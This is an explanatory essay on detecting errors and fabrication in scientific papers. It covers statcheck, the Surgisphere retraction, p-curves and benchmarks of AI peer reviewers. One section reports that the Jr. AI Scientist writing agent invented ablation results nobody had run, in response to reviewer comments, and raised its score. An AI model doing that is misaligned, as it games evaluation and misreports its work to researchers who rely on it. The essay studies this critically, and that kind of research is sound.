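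*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes statcheck, a program that checks p-values automatically. The program converts an article to plain text, finds results written in the standard psychology format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one, allowing for rounding. For example, it accepts "p < .05" for a t-statistic printed as 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom. The recalculated p-value is .055, but 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, which gives p = .0498. If the paper printed p = .03 instead, statcheck would flag a gross inconsistency, because rounding of the t-statistic can't explain that value and the result should not have counted as significant.

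Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals. Half of the articles with results the program could read contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. Etemady and Roettger found nearly the same rates in experimental linguistics (49% and 12%).

Statcheck missed about a third of the results that were extracted by hand from 49 articles, mostly because it skips tables and non-standard formats. It also raises false alarms when authors have properly adjusted a p-value for multiple tests. In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, Böschen (2024) tested it on 187 short strings of invented results and considered it unfit for checking manuscripts. Still, *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* reports that inconsistent p-values fell steeply at two journals that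 adopted it during peer review, relative to two similar journals that did not. Correcting these p-values improves the reporting but does not change how the data were collected.

### A failed check and a passed one

If the assumptions hold, an average of 3.48 from 28 answers is wrong, whatever happened in the laboratory. An invented average of 3.46 passes, because 97/28 rounds to it. A more thorough forger could make up 28 individual answers and calculate the statistics from them, so that every average and p-value would be consistent. World B in the training example also passes, since the team really obtained the 94.1% score. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), on misattributed numbers in papers by AI research agents, likewise describes such checks as testing whether the reported numbers are internally coherent.

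A reader can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a pass should change the odds that a paper is sound. Suppose sound papers always pass and the only alternative is a forger who picks decimals at random and passes 28% of the time. One pass then multiplies the odds of soundness by 1/0.28, or about 3.6. If the forger instead calculates the average from invented answers, the forged paper also always passes, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

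A failed check does not reveal what caused the inconsistency. Nuijten and colleagues point out that without the raw data, it is often impossible to tell whether the test statistic, the degrees of freedom or the p-value is wrong. The GRIM preprint discusses a trial of relaxation exercises for cancer patients that reported averages of 5.67 and 5.77 for groups of 40. Neither average is possible with ordinary rounding, but 227/40 is 5.675 and 231/40 is 5.775, so dropping the last digit would give both averages. The trial article was later retracted after wider concerns about its data and p-values.

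### The Surgisphere study

Outside knowledge can show that numbers are suspect even when they are arithmetically possible. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 patients in hospital with COVID-19 on six continents. Patients who had received the malaria drugs chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine died about 30% more often. The World Health Organization then paused part of a large trial, and France halted its own trials. The data came from Surgisphere, an American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors.

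The paper gave figures by continent without naming any hospitals, and the Australian figures were easy to compare with public records. Stats Chat (2020), a New Zealand statistics blog, pointed out that the study's data up to 14 April included 609 patients from five Australian hospitals. A few days earlier, an expert had put the number of hospital cases in the whole country at 263.

The death counts did not match either. The study reported 73 deaths in its five Australian hospitals by 21 April. *The Guardian*, in a report that Elite E Services (2020) reposted, found that Johns Hopkins University had recorded only 67 COVID-19 deaths in all of Australia by then, and that the total did not reach 73 until two days later. *The Spectator Australia* gives the national figure as 71, which is still lower than the study's count for five hospitals.

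Surgisphere said that a hospital in Asia had registered under the wrong continent. The correction removed the contradiction and left 63 Australian patients, which implies that this one hospital had supplied about 546. The corrected Australian figures were equally compatible with a genuine database containing one mislabelled hospital and with an invented database that someone had altered to remove the contradiction.

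The statistician James Watson and colleagues listed other oddities in an *Open letter to MR Mehra, SS Desai, F Ruschitzka, and AN Patel*, which had 146 signatories according to The BMJ's *Covid-19*. If the data were right, hospitals linked to Surgisphere had treated nearly a quarter of all African cases, recorded 40% of the continent's deaths, and used sophisticated electronic monitoring throughout. The average doses of hydroxychloroquine were 100 mg above the American regulator's recommendation, although two-thirds of the data came from North America. A reader could find one problem without outside knowledge, because the margins of error for Australia were so narrow that they would have required about twice as many deaths as the paper reported.

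Each of these lowers the odds that the data were genuine, but an unusual database could in principle explain several of them. Journalists gathered new evidence from outside the text by contacting hospitals. Stats Chat had considered doing the same, since Australia was small enough to make it practical. Live Science reports that the seven hospitals the journalists reached had never heard of Surgisphere and denied any involvement.

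Even the denials covered only a small part of a worldwide database. To establish whether the patients existed, an auditor needed the patient-level data and the hospital contracts, and then had to confirm a sample of records with the hospitals. The other three authors commissioned an independent review of the data's origin and completeness and of whether the analysis could be repeated. *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) explains that the reviewers withdrew because Surgisphere, citing client confidentiality, refused to hand over the full dataset, the contracts or its own full audit report. Two weeks after publication, the three authors asked *The Lancet* to retract the paper because they could no longer vouch for the data. Their notice does not say that anyone had invented the data, which they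 had no way to establish.

### Two hundred papers instead of one

Checking p-values across many papers can reveal a pattern of errors that is not visible in a single paper, where one inconsistent p-value may be a typing error. Nuijten and colleagues checked a quarter of a million p-values and found that gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant than among those reported as non-significant. Typing errors should not favour either kind of result, and the researchers suggest that the difference could reflect a systematic bias towards significant results.

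Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons devised the p-curve, which uses another such pattern, the distribution of the significant p-values in a set of studies. The article that introduced the method has more than 1,000 citations, according to Replication Index's critical blog post *What a Decade of P-Curve Tells Us About False-Positive Psychology* (2026).

When there is no real effect, every p-value is equally likely, so the significant ones spread evenly between 0 and .05. A real effect produces more very small p-values. How many more depends on the study's power, or its chance of detecting the effect. For 200 papers that each report one significant result from a standard two-sided test, the rounded expected numbers are as follows.

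| p-value | No effect | Real effect, power one-third | Real effect, power 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below .01 | 40 | 89 | 147 |
| .01 to .02 | 40 | 39 | 23 |
| .02 to .03 | 40 | 29 | 13 |
| .03 to .04 | 40 | 23 | 9 |
| .04 to .05 | 40 | 20 | 7 |

Selective reporting could give every team a significant result even when there is no effect. Each team would test one independent measure after another, stop at the first p-value below .05, and leave the earlier tests out of the paper. This would take 20 attempts on average.

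A reader may need to tell a field like this from an honest one where the effects are real and the power is one-third. A single paper with a p-value of .03 helps little, because that value is only about one and a half times as likely in the selective field. Over all possible p-values, the distance D between the two fields is about 0.25, so balanced accuracy from one paper cannot exceed 0.625. With 200 papers, the reader can count the p-values below .01 and expect about 89 in the honest field and 40 in the selective one. These counts typically vary by only six or seven, so a reader who uses 63 as the cutoff will misjudge either field less than once in a thousand times.

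The improvement follows from a general bound. If n papers are independent and all come from the same kind of field, then

smallest possible sum of the two errors ≤ (1 − D²)^(n/2)

where D is the distance for one paper. The proof starts from the overlap between the two distributions, which equals the smallest sum of errors. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so the overlap is at most Σ√(p(t)q(t)). For independent papers these sums multiply, and for one paper the sum is at most √(1 − D²). With D = 0.25 and 200 papers, the two errors together come to less than 0.002.

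If D is zero, as in Faridani's undetectable example, the bound stays at 1 no matter how many papers there are. Even when a reader can be almost certain that a field reports selectively, the p-curve describes the 200 papers as a group, so in a mixed field it does not identify which ones are unsound.

Other forms of selection can make a p-curve misleading. Suppose there is no effect, and each team runs 20 independent tests and reports the smallest p-value instead of stopping at the first significant one. Out of 200 significant results, about 57 would fall below .01 and 26 between .04 and .05. The curve is therefore skewed toward small p-values, as it would be for a real effect. Replication Index's *How Bad is P-Curve Really and Why Should We Care?* describes a set of psychology studies for which the p-curve gave an estimated power of 91%, although the share that replicated implied average power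 below 40%.

### Tortured phrases

Wording can also show a pattern across papers. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) collected odd substitutes for standard scientific terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, "flag to clamor" for signal to noise, and "leftover vitality" for a device's remaining energy. They suspected that authors had misused software for translating, rewriting or generating text, because a specialist who can cite the literature on a subject is unlikely to get its name wrong.

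They searched a large database of publications for 30 such phrases, and the Elsevier journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches. The journal's median time from submission to acceptance had also fallen, from 161 days in the 2018 to 2020 volumes to 25 days in early 2021. Some of the suspicious papers cited nonexistent literature or reused images without acknowledgement.

A tortured phrase is a reason to look more closely, but it does not show that the data are false, because an author with genuine results may have used a bad rewriting tool. The absence of such phrases is even weaker evidence that the data are genuine, because current language models use the standard terms, and a forger can write with one.

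## Would a more capable AI reviewer overcome the limit?

A more capable AI reviewer can shrink the capability gap, because it overlooks less of what the manuscript shows. It can't shrink the information gap, which is the error that even the best possible reader would make. Researchers estimate the capability gap by planting mistakes in a manuscript and checking whether reviewers find them. If the rest of the manuscript contradicts a planted mistake, an ideal reader would always notice it, so every miss counts toward the capability gap.

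### Errors planted in psychology papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors, from faulty statistics to unjustified causal claims, in ten psychology papers. The models caught his first set of errors too easily, so he wrote harder ones and deleted information that a careful reviewer would ask for. He then tested eleven set-ups, nine using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and two using commercial review tools. An LLM decided which review comments matched a planted error, and Litvak spot-checked a few of its decisions.

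OpenAI's GPT-5.5, set to reason at length, found 71 errors, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 found 30. All eleven set-ups together found 93. Adding a different model uncovered more errors, but running the same model three times did not, so here too reviewers helped most when they read differently from one another.

The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. One paper had originally described its preregistration (a plan filed before the study) and stated that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Litvak removed both passages, and no system pointed out that they were missing. A careful reader could have asked for the missing statement, so a more capable system could have too. But even a perfect reviewer could only have asked whether the researchers had left out any measures, because the edited paper didn't contain the answer.

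Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors in the ten papers with 512 comments, and 66 with 704 comments when it did not reason at length. Many of the other comments may be correct, since the original papers had flaws too, but nobody checked. A reviewer that makes 50 or 70 comments per paper will also catch some planted errors just because it comments on so much of the paper.

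Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found almost the same ceiling in other fields. They planted four kinds of errors in papers from eight subject areas. The best combination of model and program, GPT-5.5 running in the open-source OpenAIReview, caught 71.6% of the errors, and six models together caught 83.3%.

### Errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers

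*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test. The researchers took 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all posted after the models' training data ended, and made three flawed copies of each. Each copy had up to four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one general error. The 357 errors ranged from subtle (such as a typo) to blatant (such as percentages that add up to more than 100). Three LLMs voted on whether each review had found each error, and a person checked the votes for one paper.

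Each model reviewed the papers with a one-sentence request for a referee report and again with 978 lines of instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their own system, Skepthical, which combines several models with code and computer algebra and also reads the cited papers.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
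| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

Both the model and the prompt greatly affect how many errors an AI reviewer finds. Gemini found more than three times as many errors with the long prompt as with the short one, so a low score can reflect the prompt as much as the model. Skepthical's lead on astrophysics also depends on the prompt. With a more concise version of the detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 came within two percentage points of Skepthical in both fields. Two smaller open-weight models (which anyone can download) trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

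In the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 91% of the numerical errors and 91% of the mathematical ones. There were only 45 errors of each kind, so the true rates are uncertain by eight to ten percentage points, but a more capable model seems to have little room to improve on these errors.

Citation errors were harder to catch. Each planted error misreports a published paper, so the evidence against it is often in that paper and not in the manuscript. A text-only judge must then rely on what it retained from training. GPT-5.5 with the long prompt caught 18% of these errors in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models have better recall of the machine-learning literature, and more of the machine-learning errors could also be caught with only general knowledge of the field. Skepthical, which had to fetch the cited papers, caught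 47% in astrophysics and 53% in machine learning. The coding agent Claude Code had access to the same papers but never fetched one.

A more capable model can make up for some missing evidence by knowing more of the literature, but only where someone has published the facts.

### How many complaints are false?

Zubeldia and colleagues also had every system review the unaltered papers. Excluding the two specially trained open-weight reviewers, less than 9% of each system's complaints about the astrophysics papers were clearly false. The share was higher for the three single models with the long prompt on the machine learning papers, at 11.5% to 22.7%. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, the adjudicators judged 30% of the mathematics complaints false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

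These rates are shares of complaints, whereas balanced accuracy requires the share of flawless papers that a reviewer wrongly flags. Skepthical raised 106 complaints about the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper, and the adjudicators rejected only three as clearly false. The adjudicators were probably lenient, and ordinary preprints probably contain many small errors. Sorting papers by whether the AI found something wrong would work poorly, because most papers would be flagged.

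### Flaws in the reasoning

A reader can find a wrong sign by checking one equation, but has to compare separate parts of a paper to see that a conclusion claims more than the results support. Dycke and Gurevych tested this with 133 accepted papers from AI conferences. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, produce 391 copies with broken reasoning. One copy changed a claim that a system beat text-only baselines and earlier speech models to a claim that it beat all existing models. Another 540 copies had only harmless changes, such as British spelling. Human annotators examined a sample of the flawed copies and agreed that 90% of the edits in that sample damaged the paper's soundness.

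An AI reviewer that notices broken reasoning should write more remarks about soundness, devote a smaller share of its review to praise and give a lower score. Dycke and Gurevych tested twelve set-ups, using models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and found no significant difference between reviews of flawed and harmless copies on any of these three measures. To check that their method could detect a difference, they added a comment about the flaw to existing reviews and lowered the scores, and all three measures changed significantly.

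The reviewers may still have noticed occasionally, even though the averages showed no detectable effect. When the edits were harmless, reviews of the original and the edited copy shared only 27% to 57% of their statements, depending on the system. That much variation could easily hide an occasional correct remark.

*ProReviewer* (2026) measures this more directly, using 115 papers from the same collection, each with one flaw. It counts a flaw as found if the review lists it among the weaknesses. Three review programs running on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, found 15% to 21% of the flaws. A much smaller model trained to investigate papers step by step found 27%. Some of the missed flaws appeared in the system's working log but not in its review.

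Newer systems find some of these flaws but still miss about three in four. It is unclear how much of the gap between this result and GPT-5.5's 81% is due to harder errors and how much to weaker models, because neither experiment tested GPT-5.5 on this kind of broken reasoning. Neither experiment gives a false-alarm rate.

### Contradictions between figures and text

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference and checked that each was detectable from contradicting evidence still in the manuscript. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the text both with and without its figures. They found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when instructed to cross-check numbers and figures. With the ordinary prompt, neither model noticed any case in which the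 text reversed the direction of a trend.

With the ordinary prompt, giving the models figures lowered Qwen's detection rate from 11% to 6% and Pixtral's from 18% to 14%, although an ideal judge would never do worse with more information. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had never received, so a comment about a figure doesn't prove that the reviewer looked at one.

Pixtral both proposed the errors and judged which reviews found them, although a human recheck of 63 of its decisions confirmed 92% of them. Alharbi does not report how often the models raised false complaints about the unaltered manuscripts. His detection rates are probably a poor guide to current models, because GPT-5.5 did much better on similar numerical contradictions.

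Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used real mistakes in *When Figures Disagree with Text*, collecting 31 manuscripts in which human reviewers had documented a contradiction between a figure or table and the text. In one, a diagram's caption lists text as the input to a set-up, but the diagram shows a photograph going into it. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed the full manuscripts without any hint that something was wrong.

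Of 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the figure or table involved, but two LLM graders judged that only 3.3% identified the contradiction. Even these graders were too lenient. Two of the researchers checked a sample without seeing the graders' verdicts, and both confirmed only ten of the 19 accepted reviews that they could decide on.

In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues varied what the models received and separated the 20 manuscripts where the evidence was only in the figure from the 11 where it was also in the text.

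| What the model received | Contradictions identified, evidence only in the figure | Contradictions identified, evidence also in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 0% | 6.1% |
| Full pages | 1.7% | 9.1% |
| Full pages and the name of the figure to examine | 15.8% | 28.8% |

The middle column shows both the information gap and the capability gap. When the models had only the text, none of the 120 reviews identified the contradiction, as expected, because the evidence was missing. When the models had the full pages, which included the evidence, only two of 120 reviews identified it, so the remaining gap was one of capability. The number rose to 19 when the prompt named the figure without calling it flawed.

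The models did not know where to look, so the small difference between the first two rows does not show that figures hardly matter. When Zhang and colleagues let the models draw up their own shortlist of figures to check, the overall success rate was 4.8%, about the same as with no help. No person audited the reviews in this follow-up, so the comparisons are more reliable than the percentages. Zhang and colleagues also did not test naming the figure while withholding the image, so the whole improvement may not have come from seeing it.

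### Are visible errors close to solved?

AI reviewers may be close to reliably catching local errors in numbers and equations, at least when the best models are given thorough instructions. They are much further from reliably catching broken reasoning and misread figures. Newer models tend to do better, though not always. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 found 71 errors and GPT-5.4 found 56 at the same reasoning setting, but Claude Opus 4.8 found 52, fewer than the 59 found by the older Opus 4.6. Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors.

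None of these tests used GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 as a reviewer, although Zhang and colleagues used both to grade reviews. Current models may well score higher. The percentages also depend on how hard the experimenters made the errors to find. Litvak discarded a set of errors that was too easy, so his figure of 71 partly reflects that choice. He also points out that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers, and a model could score well on planted errors while missing the ones scientists make.

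Still, the case against AI reviewers shouldn't rest on the visible errors they miss today. Together, different models already find over 90% of Litvak's errors, and a better prompt alone sometimes doubles a model's score.

Developers are also training models specifically to review papers. For *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) collected 23,000 review comments on about 1,000 ICLR submissions and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each comment was correct and raised a serious concern about a main claim. Its judgments agreed with those of human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. The researchers trained a model with four billion parameters on the good comments, then rewarded it for producing more like them. It beat much larger commercial models on the researchers' own test.

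Under their definition, a comment is correct only if its premises are right "according to the paper or knowledge in the field". Suppose a reviewer of the 94.1% paper wrote that the team had hidden 19 other runs. In world B that comment would be true, but it would earn no reward because nothing in the paper would support it. This kind of training can improve how a model uses the manuscript, but it doesn't teach the model what happened outside it.

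### The same judge with and without the source

The clearest measurement of how missing evidence affects an AI judge comes from tasks other than peer review. Kumar and colleagues, whose example of the second-floor extension appeared earlier, gave one LLM judge the same material with and without its source. One of their tests used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a dataset in which people have labelled whether a source document supports each claim. Half of the claims were supported.

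Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Adding the document improved balanced accuracy by about 0.2, while switching judges without it changed the result by at most 0.022, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Flash.

The judges' two error rates added up to between 0.83 and 0.87 without the document and between 0.41 and 0.45 with it. Judges with the document had everything the labellers had, so their remaining error is presumably mostly a capability gap, apart from any mistakes in the human labels. Judges did slightly better than chance even without the document because some false claims are obviously implausible.

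A planted-error test that counts only caught errors, and not false alarms, can score an AI judge higher without the source than with it. On a set of news summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences without seeing the article, but it also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, but it also caught slightly fewer of the errors.

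Kumar and colleagues also tried to strengthen the judge without giving it the source, by adding a program that looked for contradictions within an answer. The share of errors found fell from 65% to 30%. The answers contradicted their sources but were internally consistent, much like a fabricated paper whose averages and p-values all agree. Both figures depend on a lenient method of matching complaints to errors, and a stricter method gives quite different values, so the LLM-AggreFact result is stronger evidence.

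Another comparison nearly separates the two gaps. The researchers sorted 49 types of error by where the evidence against them was. Giving the judge the source raised the share of errors it found by an average of 21 percentage points when the evidence was entirely outside the text, but lowered it by ten points when the evidence was entirely inside. The pattern is weaker without two sets of translations, in which the source made the judge worse.

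Acting on complaints from a judge that lacks the source can make answers worse. In a question-answering test, an AI assistant revised its answers after such complaints, and the share of correct answers fell from 77% to 73%. The share fell to 74% when the assistant was simply told to revise, so much of the loss may come from needless rewriting. With feedback from a judge that had the source, the share rose to 78%. A paper could get worse in the same way if its author changes a correct analysis to satisfy a mistaken reviewer.

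These results call for caution, partly because the researchers work at a company, Hosho, and recorded their predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the threshold they had set in advance, though 50 went in the expected direction. Most of the failures were quantitative predictions from their theory, while the contrast between judges with and without the source held up.

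The three judges performed similarly without the source, but Kumar and colleagues say this does not establish an upper limit on performance. A model that had memorized more of the source documents could do better.

None of the tasks involved a scientific manuscript, so the gain of 0.2 may not carry over to peer review. The judge could usually read the source document in one go, whereas the equivalent for a paper might be months of logs. Even in these tests, balanced accuracy on long-document summaries rose only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge could not make use of so much text.

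### Why planted errors cannot test for hidden facts

An experimenter plants an error by changing the manuscript, and the test is fair only if a reader can discover the change. Alharbi kept the contradicting evidence in place for this reason. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) reports that people checked a sample of the 713 planted errors in FLAWS, another collection, and found 57 of 58 valid. These precautions are right for measuring capability, but they exclude every error that leaves no trace in the text.

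If someone built such a test from the example with the 20 training runs, the flawless copy from world A and the flawed copy from world B would be identical. Even a reviewer that caught every planted error in the benchmarks above would therefore have a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on this test.

A reviewer that finds more visible mistakes might also gain some indirect evidence about hidden ones, because a team that leaves visible mistakes in a paper is probably careless with its runs too. Planted errors cannot show this connection, because the experimenters chose where to put them, regardless of how careful the original team was. To measure it, someone would have to compare the natural mistakes in a set of papers with what an audit of the same papers' code and logs finds. The connection would weaken if authors ran the AI reviewer on their own drafts, since they could correct every visible mistake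 without repeating a single experiment.

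## What changes when the text is written to satisfy the reviewer?

A team that makes an honest mistake has no reason to hide the signs of it. If the team mixes up two sample sizes, it prints the impossible average along with the others, and a GRIM test can catch it. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mistake by the team's own AI research system. The system was working on a method that separates images of familiar classes from those of unfamiliar ones, and it rescaled the scores within each batch. By convention in that field, a batch contains only familiar or only unfamiliar images, so the rescaling used information that a fair test would withhold, and the improvement was false. If the methods section mentions the rescaling, a specialist can object immediately.

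An author who knows about such a problem and wants the paper accepted can leave that sentence out, or write what a sound study would have reported. The planted-error tests reveal little about how reviewers cope with this, because in those tests someone added errors to a good manuscript instead of hiding the problems in a bad one.

### Imitation and the distance between the worlds

In the two-world model, the texts of sound work follow the distribution p and those of unsound work follow q. If teams with unsound work can write what a sound team would have written, with the same probabilities, q becomes equal to p and the distance D falls to 0. To do this, they only need to know what a sound paper about their method would look like, not whether the method works.

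Suppose a share s of the authors of unsound work do this and the rest make honest mistakes. Unsound manuscripts then come from a mixture:

q′(t) = (1 − s)q(t) + s p(t)

Subtracting this from p(t) leaves (1 − s)(p(t) − q(t)) for every text, so the new distance is

D′ = (1 − s)D

If honest mistakes leave enough traces that D = 0.9, an ideal reader can reach a balanced accuracy of 0.95. If half of the unsound manuscripts are imitations, D′ is 0.45 and the ideal reader's balanced accuracy drops to about 0.73. This loss is entirely in the information gap, so a better reviewer can't recover it.

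Forgers often make mistakes, such as inventing averages that cannot occur or effects that are too clean. But they can also run an AI reviewer on the draft and correct whatever it finds. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which used no such feedback, LLM reviewers that saw only the paper accepted up to 82% of papers with entirely invented experiments, and their attempts to detect the fabrication barely beat chance.

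### A reviewer asks for more experiments

Text can drift towards what reviewers like even when no one intends fraud. Jr. AI Scientist, a system built by Miyai and colleagues at the University of Tokyo, starts from a published paper and its code. It proposes an improvement, runs experiments until the results beat the original, and writes a new paper. It then revises the draft several times, partly in response to comments from AI reviewers.

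During development, an AI reviewer sometimes complained that a draft had too few ablation studies, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The writing agent often responded by adding results from ablation studies that nobody had run, and the review score went up. Miyai and colleagues point out that a human author would have to go through the files of experimental results to discover that the added results were false.

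They tried two remedies. The first was an explicit instruction, "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS," for cases where the feedback called for new experiments or unavailable data. The agent still tended to invent results unless it also had enough correct information about the real experiments. The second remedy, which proved particularly important, was to give the agent a structured summary of the results that described each setting and its outcome in detail. The system also converted the ablation results into tables automatically, which greatly reduced copying errors.

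These measures make it easier for a cooperative author to write a true paper, but they don't help an outside reviewer, who cannot tell from the manuscript whether the author used them.

They also did not end the fabrication. When the researchers compared three finished papers with the code and results, at least two described auxiliary experiments that had never happened. These experiments were in the ablations and analysis, where a human reviewer is less likely to notice fabrication than in the main results.

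A high review score did not guarantee that a paper was accurate. The researchers generated 18 papers, six from each of three published ones, and chose one from each set of six by inspecting the text, results and code. For one starting paper, they picked a draft that an AI reviewer had scored at 6 out of 10, although others had scored 6.25 and 6.5. The higher-scoring drafts contained more false numbers and claims.

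This evidence comes from developers' observations of one system, which used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Miyai and colleagues did not run a controlled experiment to test the effect of the reviewer's request, and they give no figures for how often the agent invented results or how much the score rose. A newer agent may invent less, but a reviewer with only the text would have to rely on that improvement without being able to confirm it.

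### When imitation costs too much

Reviewers can use the text to tell good work from bad if imitating good work takes more effort than it is worth to researchers whose work is bad. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked this out for employers who can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant is.

In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y but the more productive ones only y/2, because they find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers net 2 − y* if they meet the requirement and 1 if they don't study, so they won't study if y* is above 1. More productive workers net 2 − y*/2 if they meet it, so they will study if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two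 groups completely, even though education makes nobody more productive.

If studying cost everyone y/2, the sorting would fail. Every worker would study if the requirement were below 2, and none would if it were above 2. Spence concludes that a signal can distinguish applicants only if it costs the more capable ones less.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, applies a similar idea to papers. A plausible manuscript used to require expertise, data and months of work, so writing one was a sign that the author was serious. Ma argues that AI has made such manuscripts much easier to write but not comparably easier to check.

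An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose acceptance is worth 10 to an author, in any unit, and a well-imitated paper has a 0.25 chance of acceptance. If the imitation costs 4, the author expects to lose:

0.25 × 10 − 4 = −1.5

If it costs 1, the author expects to gain:

0.25 × 10 − 1 = 1.5

To deter fabrication at the lower cost, a journal or employer needs an expected penalty above 1.5, where the expected penalty is the chance of exposure multiplied by the harm exposure does to the author. If one fabricated paper in ten is exposed, the harm must exceed 15, or one and a half times the value of an acceptance. If only one in a hundred is exposed, the harm must exceed 150, which may be more than a career is worth. When the imitation is good, exposure has to come from outside the text, for example from an audit, a failed replication or a colleague who talks.

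The journal could instead accept fewer papers. If an author loses 1 unit by fabricating a paper, fabrication is no longer worthwhile once the chance of acceptance falls below 0.1. But if fabricated papers read like sound ones, the journal must also accept fewer than one in ten sound papers.

The higher cost gives less protection than the first calculation suggests, because authors can send a rejected manuscript elsewhere. If resubmission adds no cost and the second journal decides independently, the chance that at least one of two journals accepts the paper is 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44. An imitation with a cost of 4 then has an expected gain of about 0.4. The higher cost therefore never ruled out fraud, and Ma accepts that unreliable papers existed long before AI.

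Cheap writing also gives authors a reason to produce more manuscripts. If an imitation costs 0.1, each manuscript yields an expected 2.4, and the author can produce another the same afternoon. The agent that used the most resources in the Jr. AI Scientist system ran on a $200-a-month subscription. That covered writing and debugging real experiments, which a forger can skip, as well as writing the papers.

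For reports of experiments, AI may even reverse Spence's condition, making evidence easier to fake than to produce honestly. An ablation study takes computing time to run, but inventing one takes only a sentence and a row in a table. Suppose a strict reviewer demands five more ablations, and each takes 0.5 units of effort for an honest team and 0.05 for a forger. If the submission's expected value is 2.5 in the same units, the honest team uses all of it on the ablations, while the forger uses 0.25 and still comes out ahead. Demanding more evidence in the text would then drive honest teams away first. The effect is probably weaker than this, because honest researchers also run ablations to learn the answer.

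Ma doubts that better AI will restore the balance between writing papers and checking them. People who want papers with little effort can keep using unreliable systems, and a more capable generator lets one person produce many more papers that somebody has to check. Ma's position paper does not measure the effort of writing or checking. Part of its case rests on benchmarks in which AI reviewers missed most serious errors, and the recent results on planted errors weaken that part. The effort needed to read a manuscript carefully is probably falling about as fast as the effort needed to write one, but better reading does not reduce the work of finding out whether the experiments took place.

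Some venues have responded by making authors do more before they can post. Ma reports that in October 2025 arXiv's computer science section began requiring survey articles to pass peer review before posting, because generative AI had made papers without new results so quick to write. The rule adds work for every survey author, careful or careless, so it separates the two only as well as the earlier peer review did.

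### What can a reader infer from silence?

A seller who discloses facts that the buyer can check may be convincing even if the disclosure costs nothing, so costly signals are not the only way to separate good from bad.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can say nothing or state a minimum, but cannot lie, because the buyer can later count the apples. If the seller promises at least six, a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the true number, even when it is low.

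*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot misreport them. If the buyer can detect any withholding and communication is free, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. In another version of the model, the salesman reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest, as a team does when it publishes only the best of 20 runs.

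For this reasoning to work in peer review, the reviewer must know that the evidence exists and be able to check it. Suppose every laboratory kept a complete and tamper-proof log of its training runs, and everyone knew it. A team that had made a single run would attach its log, and a reviewer could safely assume that a team that left its log out had something to hide. The sentence "we trained the model once" doesn't allow the same inference, because a team that made 20 runs can write it too. Grossman argues that buyers would treat a checkable claim without a guarantee as a lie, so making one is no better than saying nothing. By that standard, much of what a manuscript reports about its experiments is no more convincing to a reviewer than leaving it out.

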